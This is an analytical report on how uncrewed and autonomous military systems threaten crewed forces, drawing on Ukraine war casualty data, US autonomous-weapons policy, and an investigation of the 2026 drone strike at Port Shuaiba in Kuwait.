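# How autonomous military systems change the threat to human-crewed armed forces

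## What the machines are and how much they do alone

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, land vehicles and vessels that fight, scout or carry loads with nobody aboard. A human operator usually steers the machine from a distance over a control link, by radio, satellite or cable. Some machines do part of the work alone, and a few can reportedly pick a target and attack it without further human action. Crewed forces are the troops in the combat area and the vehicles, ships and aircraft they crew or accompany. These forces now fight both against uncrewed systems and alongside them. Most evidence about the results comes from the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

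### The main kinds of machine

A drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person or software steers it. The most numerous kind by far is the first-person-view or FPV drone, a small quadcopter whose operator sees through its camera with goggles and usually crashes it into the target with an explosive charge. Drones of this class, such as Ukraine's Vyriy-10, cost around $500 and reach perhaps 10 to 20 kilometres. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how crews can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a flying radio relay by changing parts. Early wartime models had seven-inch propellers, but units then moved to nine- and ten-inch models, which carry more and fly further.

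A one-way attack drone flies a long distance and explodes on its target. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia also builds, has a range of up to about 2,000 kilometres, and cost estimates range from $20,000 to $50,000. The basic version follows a programmed route to programmed coordinates, and nobody steers it after launch.

On land, ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and sometimes fight. The TerMIT, a tracked carrier from the Ukrainian firm Tencore, costs about $15,000 and covers roughly 20 kilometres. At sea, drone boats travel on the surface and often carry explosives or missiles. Ukraine's Magura V5 costs about $250,000 or a little more and has a range of about 800 kilometres.

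Uncrewed combat aircraft, which release bombs or missiles and return to base, are among the most expensive of these machines. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a range of about 1,850 kilometres and costs about $30 million, as much as some 60,000 FPV drones. Several air forces are developing faster jets to fly beside crewed fighters. Prices and ranges like these come from makers, buyers and enemies, who all have reasons to distort them, so only their orders of magnitude are reliable.

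### Who acts at each step of an attack

An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it, and assessing the damage. Under plain remote control, a person does all of this through a camera. Terminal guidance hands one step to software, which steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. This is useful because an enemy can jam the control link with radio noise, and a drone often loses its signal anyway as it drops towards the ground. An autonomous weapon system goes much further and selects the target itself.

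| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The operator searches by camera, often with help from a scout drone's crew | As under remote control | Software searches an area that people set beforehand |
| Identify | The operator judges the camera picture | The operator, often with software that marks likely targets | Software compares sensor readings with stored target types |
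| Decide | The operator | The operator, who locks the drone on to one target | Software, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Strike | The operator steers until impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software |
| Assess | A scout drone's crew, or the operator if the machine survives | A scout drone's crew | A scout drone's crew, or nobody |

The third row separates autonomous weapons from the rest. A basic Shahed may fly for hours without an operator, but it isn't an autonomous weapon, because people choose its target coordinates before launch. An autonomous weapon doesn't need modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, looks for radar transmitters and attacks the ones it detects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon from the start.

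### Directive 3000.09

Most writers borrow their definition from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The category also covers operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let an operator watch and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons with terminal guidance, provided the operator decides what to attack.

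The classification then depends largely on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a type of target, such as every tank of a given model, does not. So a drone ordered to attack any tank inside a certain area is an autonomous weapon by this test, even though a person chose the area.

The distinction will be hard to apply in real attacks. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a group of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. If the drones hit an unlawful target, it is also hard to say whether the commander who approved the first target is responsible.

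The directive bans none of these weapons, though many people believe it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which it defines only loosely. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons can skip that review, as can supervised autonomous systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. American policy therefore already accepts that software may pick the targets when missiles are seconds away. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, which seems to exclude simple FPV drones.

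In public debate, people tend to speak instead of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", where the machine proceeds unless the person steps in. Just Security roughly equates the first with the semi-autonomous category and the second with the operator-supervised one. The directive's glossary contains neither phrase, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version, noted that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

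The same hardware can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on every target, which puts the human in the loop. Telling which applies requires knowing the crew's orders, which a commander can change overnight.

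American rules are changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The senator, Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and could tempt enemies to trigger such accidents.

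The deadline passed on 3 September. No report of a new text had surfaced by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. A newer version may exist, because the Pentagon does revise such documents quietly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes new targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the doctrine discusses AI-initiated action as a future development.

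No international rule specifically governs autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that at talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The talks required unanimity, so they ended with a plan for two more years of discussion. Ukraine has more experience with these machines than almost anyone, yet it had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied its forces in 2025. Its soldiers often say "autonomous" when they mean uncrewed, so attacks reported as autonomous may only have been uncrewed.

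### From the Predator to the mass-produced drone

In 1995 the United States sent the Predator, a slow propeller aircraft with its crew on the ground, to watch the war in Bosnia. It carried only cameras then, but six years later the Americans armed it with missiles and used it in Afghanistan. For a long time afterwards, only a few rich states used armed drones, against much weaker opponents whose skies they controlled. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study by Molloy, draws on 38 interviews, many with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. It counts only three countries with armed drones in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 in 2026. The rise after 2024 is so steep that the last two counts probably use different criteria, but the number has clearly grown.

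Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the kind of machine that mattered. Both armies took up hobby aircraft. One Ukrainian operator told Molloy that a shop-bought Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, flies about 3 kilometres out, and that better antennas and signal boosters stretch this to 15 on a day without jamming. Factories followed. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. CSIS puts Ukraine's output for 2024 at nearly 2 million. In 2025, by Molloy's figures, more than 500 companies turned out 4.5 million FPV drones alone, about 900 times the 2022 total. (Molloy's text has "900 per cent", which understates the growth enormously.)

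Ukrainian forces use up drones at a matching rate, roughly 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy adds that output could double in 2026 if foreign funding continues, and mentions a potential of 20 million a year. The 20 million figure is more than four times the output of 2025 and is better read as an ambition.

Military organisation has changed along with output. Ukraine has created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, the first in the world. The United States plans a four-star headquarters for them, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo made public in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

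### How much autonomy is in use at the end of 2026

Most of these machines still have a pilot. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), an August Carnegie Endowment paper by a former US Army aviation officer, finds that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in Ukraine are far from autonomous and that most FPV drones are only as good as the person flying them. Even when Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi in December 2024 using only machines, people steered them from a distance. Swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, are immature and still work under at least one pilot. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated".

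A basic Shahed has no pilot once it is in the air, so Steckler's further claim that every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot is not literally true. Humans do still decide what these systems attack, with a few disputed exceptions. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had done the same in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes. Such cases are hard for outsiders to settle, because a wreck may show what software was on board but not whether it was switched on. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that American forces have fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, and no known official denial.

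Terminal guidance is the form of autonomy that has spread. In 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. By November 2026 Mother Jones was reporting that software takes control of many drones in the war for the last 500 metres, though the exact proportion is uncertain. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since The Fourth Law sells its guidance module for $300. Steckler observes that American weapons have had target recognition and terminal guidance for decades, but armies can now fit them more cheaply and widely.

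Choosing a target is harder for a machine than flying into one. The software has to tell a working tank from a burned-out one or a plywood decoy, even in smoke or rain. A small drone can carry only a limited battery and limited computing power, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on such hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Engineers are narrowing that gap, and armies that lose their control links to jamming every day have a strong reason to use whatever the engineers produce.

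A crewed force faces a great many machines that people pilot remotely, a growing number that finish the attack alone, and perhaps a few that choose their own targets. Its first concern is how these machines find and kill soldiers, sailors and aircrew, and what protection works. Its second is whether commanders can still control the force's own machines once an enemy jams, deceives or hijacks them. Its third is how people and machines work together, since a machine can take a soldier's place on a dangerous road but can also mistake that soldier for the enemy.

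## How drones make movement near the front deadly

Soldiers in Ukraine call the belt of land on both sides of the front the kill zone, because drones can find and strike almost anything that moves there. People in deep cover can survive there for a long time. They are in most danger when they leave cover to attack, fetch supplies or carry out the wounded, which no army can avoid doing for long.

### From a sighting to a strike

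An attack usually begins with a scout drone that watches one stretch of ground until its battery runs low and another replaces it. Thousands of drones fly along the 1,200-kilometre front every day, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), so a drone operator will probably see a soldier who leaves a dugout in clear weather.

The scout's crew marks the sighting on a digital map that other units share. Ukraine's main system, Delta, merges drone video and other sensor data into one live picture. The defence ministry required all units to use it from August 2025, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Such a map soon holds more sightings than anyone can act on. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a February 2026 study by the French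 Institute of International Relations (Ifri), finds that the side that sorts its sightings and acts on them faster has the advantage.

An FPV crew within range then flies a drone at the target. Flying time accounts for much of the delay, since a drone at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that Ukrainian units using software to help identify targets have sometimes destroyed them just over 30 seconds after detecting them. In those cases, an armed drone must already have been in the air nearby.

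Running rarely helps once a drone is chasing a soldier. Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Reuters that drones chased him and two comrades into a building, and one followed them inside before he could pick up his rifle. It bounced off his helmet and exploded beside his leg, shattering his knee. Oleksandr Potapov, a battalion medical officer interviewed in Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026), said that whether shell fragments hit a soldier used to depend on luck, while an FPV drone flies straight at its victim.

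If the first drone misses or leaves survivors, the crews send more. A Ukrainian soldier whose job is to shoot down drones told Reuters that 54 of them had attacked a single target within an hour, some circling while others dived. If these were FPV drones at about $500 each, the attack cost around $27,000, which an army can easily justify spending to destroy one armoured vehicle.

Rescuers are especially attractive targets because soldiers carrying a stretcher move slowly and close together, so one drone can hit several of them. A Ukrainian medic with the call sign Winnie told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio traffic and send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation". Russian troops also find casualty collection points, often within hours of medics moving them.

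### The depth of the kill zone

Early in the war, the kill zone was perhaps 3 to 5 kilometres deep on each side of the front, roughly the range of an unmodified hobby drone. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands a Ukrainian corps near Pokrovsk, put its depth in mid-2026 at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, 2026).

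Other estimates differ partly because people mean different things by the term. In May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War put the area where drones pose an elevated risk to any person or vehicle at 15 to 25 kilometres. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that Russia's longer-range drones had widened the zone to 50 kilometres from the front. That figure may be the distance of the furthest regular strikes, or the combined width of the belts on both sides. Lasiichuk's numbers describe one sector and come from a warring party, but they fit the institute's range. They also fit medics' reports that their vehicles now have to stop 10 to 20 kilometres short of the most forward positions.

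Soldiers cover the remaining distance on foot. Walking 20 kilometres at 4 kilometres an hour takes five hours, much of it under observation. A truck might have covered the same distance in half an hour.

### How small risks add up

A single trip may be fairly safe, but soldiers have to make many. If the risk of being hit is *p* on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of completing *n* trips unharmed is:

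(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each trip carries a 2 per cent risk, an illustrative figure because neither army publishes a real one. A driver might accept that risk for one urgent delivery, but the chance of completing 50 trips is only 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent.

Halving the risk of each trip raises the chance of surviving all 50 to about 60 per cent. Making 25 trips instead of 50 has almost the same effect and requires no new equipment, which helps to explain why commanders now leave soldiers in the same dugout for months. These long stays exhaust the soldiers, and rescuers may be unable to reach anyone who is wounded there.

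A deeper zone makes travel much more dangerous. If every kilometre is equally dangerous, a route five times as long raises a 2 per cent risk per trip to nearly 10 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50 trips falls below 1 per cent. The actual risk is lower, because there are fewer drones further from the front and soldiers wait for fog or rain. But when someone needs blood or ammunition, they can't always wait for the weather to change.

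### What share of casualties drones cause

According to Reuters' summary of the Ifri report, drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the 70 to 80 per cent that Ukraine was already reporting early that year, so the two figures may not be independent.

Most of the other figures come from inside one of the armies. IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025) describes a survey of wounded soldiers that Russian military doctors published in a defence ministry journal. *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, quotes General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief. In *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine*, Shertz, an American emergency physician, cites numbers from Noble Slave, a Ukrainian military-medicine group,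 but warns that he doesn't know how the group collected them.

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noble Slave, Ukraine | Combat deaths in its own data, January to September 2024 | FPV drones 26.3% |
| Russian military doctors | About 6,000 wounded Russians, outside periods of assault; published March 2025 | Drones over 75%, artillery 20%, small arms 4% |
| Potapov, Ukrainian battalion medical officer | Injuries, early 2026 | FPV drones about 90% |
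| General Syrskyi, Ukraine | "Fire damage" along the whole front, early 2026 | Drones up to 60% |
| General Lasiichuk, Ukraine | Damage on both sides in one corps's sector, mid-2026 | Drones 70–80%, artillery under 30% |

The Russian survey is the most convincing of these because it has a known sample and the doctors who conducted it had no obvious reason to overstate the harm done by Ukraine's drones. However, it covers only positional fighting, when neither side was on the offensive. The same doctors had studied injuries during assaults in 2024 and found that 94.4 per cent came from blast and fragments, but they didn't separate drone injuries from shell injuries. Drones may well cause a smaller share of injuries when infantry are attacking and come within rifle range of each other.

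Another problem with Ukraine's counts of Russian losses is that they rely heavily on video. Forces News (2026) reports a Ukrainian count of 33,019 Russian soldiers hit by drones in December 2025, about twice the figure for July. Ukraine's defence minister gave a total of 35,000 Russians killed or severely wounded in December, all with video confirmation. Together, these figures would put the drone share at about 94 per cent, far above Syrskyi's estimate. A count that requires video will favour drones, because they carry cameras, and will miss many of the soldiers killed by shells in woods or cellars.

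There is little independent medical research. Neubert, Seidelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review*, analysed 125 studies of blast injuries from around the world, but none of the studies they found from Ukraine met their criteria. Spilsbury, Miles and colleagues, in *Medicine in the drone age*, describe more injuries to the head, neck and hearing since drones became common. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, told Ukrainska Pravda (2025) that fragments cause 81.3 per cent of wounds and bullets 18.7 per cent, but a surgeon can't always tell whether a fragment came from a drone or a shell.

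By 2025, drones very likely caused most casualties on both sides, probably between 60 and 80 per cent. More exact figures are not very reliable, and figures from 2022 no longer reflect current conditions.

### Why more of the wounded die

In most modern wars, an army has had three to five soldiers wounded for each one killed. Among Russian soldiers in Ukraine, the dead may now outnumber the wounded. ArmyInform cites calculations by the analysis centre of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supplies the army, that Russia still had three wounded for each soldier killed in spring 2024, but that the dead made up 56 per cent of its losses by late 2025. President Zelensky, citing Ukrainian intelligence, put the share at 62 per cent in March 2026, a figure the Kyiv Independent could not verify (*A grim record?*, 2026).

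These are one side's claims about its enemy, and they conflict with at least one outside estimate. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties since the invasion, including 275,000 to 325,000 deaths, or 23 to 27 per cent of the total. (The Kyiv Independent's ratio of about one to four, derived from these numbers, compares the dead with all casualties, not with the wounded.) A source in Zelensky's office said the share had been about 35 per cent even before 2025. If the share started there and then rose, the average over the whole war can't be as low as 27 per cent. Some of the soldiers CSIS counted as missing are probably dead, which would narrow the gap.

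The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. Several European governments also saw a higher proportion of deaths among Russian casualties and attributed it to drones, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ukrinform's *Russia’s battlefield losses surge in recent weeks due to Ukrainian drones*. These governments support Ukraine, so they aren't neutral, but they have their own intelligence services.

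Ukraine gives a much better ratio for its own forces, one killed for every five wounded, according to Euromaidan Press. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a 2026 medical review, cites an estimate of 70,000 Ukrainians killed and 140,000 wounded over two years of fighting, or one killed for every two wounded. The official ratio is hard to believe for the period since the kill zone deepened, given Ukrainian medics' accounts.

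One explanation for the rise is that FPV drones often carry enough explosive to kill a person outright, as Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the Kyiv Independent. But Noble Slave's data from 2024 shows a killed-in-action rate of only 3.6 per cent for FPV attacks. If that figure is roughly right, delay in reaching a surgeon is the bigger cause.

There is strong evidence of delays in evacuating the wounded on both sides. The Russian survey found that the time to get a wounded soldier to surgery had tripled to 14.5 hours. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average. Doctors call the first 60 minutes after an injury the "golden hour" because treatment in that time saves the most lives. He thought other countries should prepare for a "golden day" at best. His hospital once received a soldier who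 had worn a tourniquet for more than two months. Winnie estimated that 80 per cent of those who could have survived with timely evacuation died at the front. This is one medic's impression, and Winnie is rarely called out any more because the trips have become too dangerous.

Hospital records can understate the harm drones do, because they leave out soldiers who die before reaching care. *Impact of combat conditions on casualties and surgical care* (Kasimov et al., 2025) examined Russian soldiers who needed surgery and found that drones had injured three-quarters of those who reached specialist care. The proportion of severe wounds had fallen by 15.4 per cent and that of minor wounds had risen by 49.9 per cent. Kasimov and colleagues link these changes mainly to slower evacuation. On the Ukrainian side, Potapov also reports that most soldiers who reach his colleagues have light injuries,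 because the badly wounded die on the way or never set out.

Russian and Ukrainian doctors give conflicting accounts of isolated wounds. Kasimov and colleagues report a 53.2 per cent rise in them, while Humeniuk says that Ukrainian surgeons now very rarely see one. This may be because the Russian sample contains more lightly injured men. In Ukrinform's *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries*, Humeniuk adds that a smaller proportion of patients now recover well enough to serve again. The army also loses the experience of those who cannot return.

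Russian tactics probably account for some of the deaths. Attackers are wounded in the open, far from their own medics, and Melnyk says that Russian commanders won't risk other soldiers to fetch them. His evidence comes from the complaints of Russian soldiers and pro-war bloggers rather than from Ukrainian propaganda.

### How the infantry adapted

Russian infantry now usually attack in groups of one to three. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the men slip between Ukrainian positions, using ruins and underground passages for cover, and gather at an agreed point in the rear. When enough have arrived, usually about a squad, they attack a Ukrainian strongpoint. Since both sides hold scattered positions with gaps between them, the two armies are intermingled and the front is no longer a continuous line.

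A May 2026 analysis by Euromaidan Press found that 60 to 70 per cent of infiltrators die before they reach Ukrainian lines. Commanders who accept such losses can still get some men through. If each of three men has a 35 per cent chance of arriving, and their fates are independent, at least one arrives about 73 per cent of the time. The real chance is lower because men who move together often die together.

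It gained Russia ground for a while. Russian forces took about a third more territory in 2025 than in 2024, and they captured Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign in which drones struck the roads that supplied its defenders. Their average advance then slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, according to the institute's count, which excludes areas that infiltrators entered but did not hold.

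Drones made supplying troops as dangerous as attacking. In July 2025 a Ukrainian soldier said Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so troops carried supplies in on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War. FPV drone attacks along highways caused 70 per cent of the injuries at one medical facility in that area, including injuries to civilians. In some places Russian troops have gone back to using donkeys and horses for transport, and Ukrainian troops use hand carts. A Russian general, Viktor Sobolev, defended the use of animals by saying it was better to lose a donkey than two men in a car.

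Ukraine has covered many roads near the front with nets that catch FPV drones, and teams of drone hunters patrol those roads. Ground robots now carry some of the loads and the wounded. Medical teams have to keep moving even well behind the infantry. A medic near Pokrovsk told Manila Bulletin (2025) that his team had relocated 17 times in two and a half years, and that they could hear FPV drones during the most recent move.

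Ukraine has also put fewer people at the front. Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at St Andrews, told the Kyiv Independent that this was a sensible response to how deadly the front had become. Having fewer people there saves lives, but it leaves the gaps that Russian infiltrators walk through.

### What is left for the tank

Valentyn Bohdanov commands a Ukrainian tank platoon in the Kharkiv region. His T-72, captured from the Russians, sits under netting near the front and fires from there like artillery. He told Reuters that tanks won't go into an open field because FPV drones would hit them from all sides, and that the army should cut back on tanks in favour of long-range guns.

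Lighter armour has the same problem. Lasiichuk recalled that 20 to 30 Russian soldiers could once ride an infantry fighting vehicle almost up to a Ukrainian position. Drones now make such a vehicle an easy target. Expensive Western tanks have done no better. By March 2025 Ukraine had lost the use of 19 of the 31 Abrams tanks it received from the United States in 2023, according to a Ukrainian official cited by IStories via *The New York Times*. Drones caused some of those losses, though the official didn't say how many.

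The decline of massed armour began before cheap drones were common. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* dates it to the spring of 2022, when the invasion stalled and Russia switched from attacking with divisions and brigades to attacking with companies and smaller groups. Ukraine's drone industry was still tiny that year, so drones can't have been the main reason. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, finds that Russian military thinkers readily admit that their army has failed to make rapid breakthroughs with tanks in the lead. It notes that poor training played a role, though the thinkers mostly look to new technology for the answer.

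Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Reuters in February 2026 that armies still used tanks in towns and in bad weather, and that it was too early to dismiss them. Ukrainian armour was moving again within weeks.

In March, Ukrainian armoured vehicles in the Oleksandrivka sector got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In May, others advanced at least 2 to 5 kilometres in the Borova sector. The institute thinks such attacks were impossible in 2025. It relies largely on videos whose locations analysts have confirmed, and on Ukrainian reports and Russian bloggers, so its evidence is more reliable for where vehicles went than for how many came back.

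Ukraine prepared these attacks for months. Its forces struck Russian air defences, supply routes and drone crews, and shot down more Russian drones. A Russian blogger claimed that during the February fighting in Dnipropetrovsk region, Ukraine flew 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 kilometres deep. Russian troops also lost access to the Starlink satellite network on 1 February. The institute thinks this helped but was not the main cause, because the operation had started at least three days earlier. The vehicles moved while the defenders had too few working drones to stop them, and neither army has yet turned such an opening into a breakthrough.

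### Whether drones have revolutionised land war

Mandle (2025), a researcher at the US Army War College, makes the best-argued sceptical case in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*. He accepts that drones are useful but sees them as a step in a longer development of sensors and precise weapons. He thinks a revolutionary weapon would change who wins wars. Both sides in Ukraine have drones, so neither has gained a decisive advantage, and drones have not made up for a shortage of soldiers.

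He also questions how much FPV drones destroy. Reportedly, most of their hits on tanks and other armoured vehicles come after a mine or anti-tank missile has stopped the vehicle, and the drones account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vehicles destroyed. Artillery and missiles still dominated Ukraine's long-range and precision fire when he wrote.

His text describes the war up to about the end of 2024, and casualty figures since then support him less. Even for 2024, the share of vehicles is a poor measure of the effect on people. An immobile tank is still worth destroying, because its owners could otherwise tow it away and repair it. Counts of destroyed vehicles also leave out those that stay hidden because of drones, such as Bohdanov's T-72, which is intact but no longer does a tank's job.

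Artillery is a better argument for the sceptics. If Syrskyi is right that drones do up to 60 per cent of the damage, other weapons still do at least 40 per cent, and the Russian doctors traced a fifth of injuries to shells even in quiet periods. Mines and guns also force troops on to routes that drones can watch, and CSIS reports that Russian forces have used drones to drive Ukrainian columns into minefields. Drones are therefore not the only reason movement near the front is deadly. But counting casualties by the weapon that caused them understates the drones' part, since scout drones find targets for the guns.

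Neither side has won with drones because both have them, but this doesn't show that drones changed little. Both sides in the First World War had machine guns, and few historians would say that machine guns left land warfare unchanged. Ifri describes much of the present war as an "air battle of mutual denial", in which each side stops the other from moving. Mandle also relied on analysts who expected Russia's larger army to outlast Ukraine and expected peace talks in 2025 to favour Moscow. Instead, Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres in April 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Drones were one of several reasons, and a few good months for Ukraine don't show who will win the war.

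The armoured attacks of 2026 support both sides of the debate over whether drones are a weapon like any other. They show that forces can open the kill zone, as one would expect if people learn to counter drones as they have other weapons. But Ukraine first had to win control of the low airspace over the sector, which nobody planning a tank attack in 2021 would have made the top priority. By April 2026 Ukraine had only 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one along the whole front, according to an official in Zelensky's office, so it had to concentrate them and accept weaker cover elsewhere.

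Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "revolution". Drones have clearly changed how soldiers near the front move, eat and get to hospital, and attacking now brings much higher losses. Mandle's stricter test is whether drones change who wins, which remains unproven. He expects them to pass it only if armies adopt fully autonomous swarms. The strongest evidence against a revolution would be an army repeatedly breaking through with armour while the enemy's drones are still flying, which neither side had managed by May 2026.

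## Why bases far from the front are hard to defend against drones

Headquarters, depots and airfields used to be fairly safe if they lay out of range of the enemy's guns and the enemy had a weak air force. One-way attack drones now threaten any base within about 2,000 kilometres of a launch site. Defenders stop most of these drones. The rest get through because nobody detects them in time, because too many arrive at once, or because stopping them costs more than the defenders can keep paying.

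### The strike on Port Shuaiba

The deadliest attack on American troops in the Iran war used a single drone. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the war, the drone hit an Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial seaport in Kuwait about 100 kilometres from Iran, killing six soldiers and wounding 35.

The dead belonged to the 103rd Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve unit from Iowa that managed supplies. Shortly before the war, commanders moved the unit there from Camp Arifjan, a larger and better-defended base about 16 kilometres away, to spread their troops out. Planners thought Iran was unlikely to attack a commercial port, according to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. But one soldier told CBS News he had seen intelligence that listed the post as a possible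 Iranian target (*Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, 2026).

The command post was a tin-roofed building about as wide as three trailers. Concrete walls surrounded it to stop the blast from a mortar shell or rocket landing outside, but nothing protected it from above. The night before the strike, soldiers saw small quadcopters hovering over the port and suspected that Iran was studying how they reacted to alarms. Major Billy Key reported the quadcopters to his superiors but knew of no action that followed, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026).

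At 7 a.m. an alarm sent the soldiers to their bunkers. A loudspeaker gave the all-clear at about 9.38, so they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. (Survivors told CBS News that the all-clear came at about 9.15 and the strike half an hour later.) Some soldiers heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds, but no alarm went off. The keys to the vehicles meant for the wounded were inside the wrecked building, so soldiers drove them to Kuwaiti hospitals in other vehicles they found.

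Army investigators concluded that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the Iranian drone that killed six US troops in Kuwait, according to a heavily redacted report that the Associated Press obtained on 2 December. A person familiar with the findings told The Washington Post that a jet-powered Shahed had dived vertically on to the building, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Military briefers told the troops' families that the drone used new technology that was "undetectable" at the time. However, Russia had already used jet-powered Shaheds against Ukraine in 2025, so the technology was not entirely new.

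The investigators also wrote that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, and the readable parts of their report recommend no disciplinary action. Sworn statements in the same report contradict them. Several soldiers said they had tried and failed to get a counter-drone system for the port, and one recalled the Army answering that this was "not a priority". Another said the Army had refused a unit's request for overhead cover because another location came first. Two military officials said the port had no American system that could intercept drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Six US Service Members Killed in Kuwait After Hegseth Allegedly Overrode Warnings* (2026).

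Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in July that nobody had denied a request for drone defences "at any level". Baldwin (2026), a senator from Wisconsin, wrote to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, citing soldiers' accounts that contradict Hegseth and a report that the command had too few counter-drone systems. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics in the region, told investigators that the unit had practised for drone attacks and had high perimeter walls, enough bunkers and upgraded bunker doors, but another soldier told them that his bunker had no doors.

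Some of this dispute may depend on what counts as a formal request, and the redactions make that hard to settle. But several soldiers gave similar accounts under oath, which makes Hegseth's blanket denial hard to believe.

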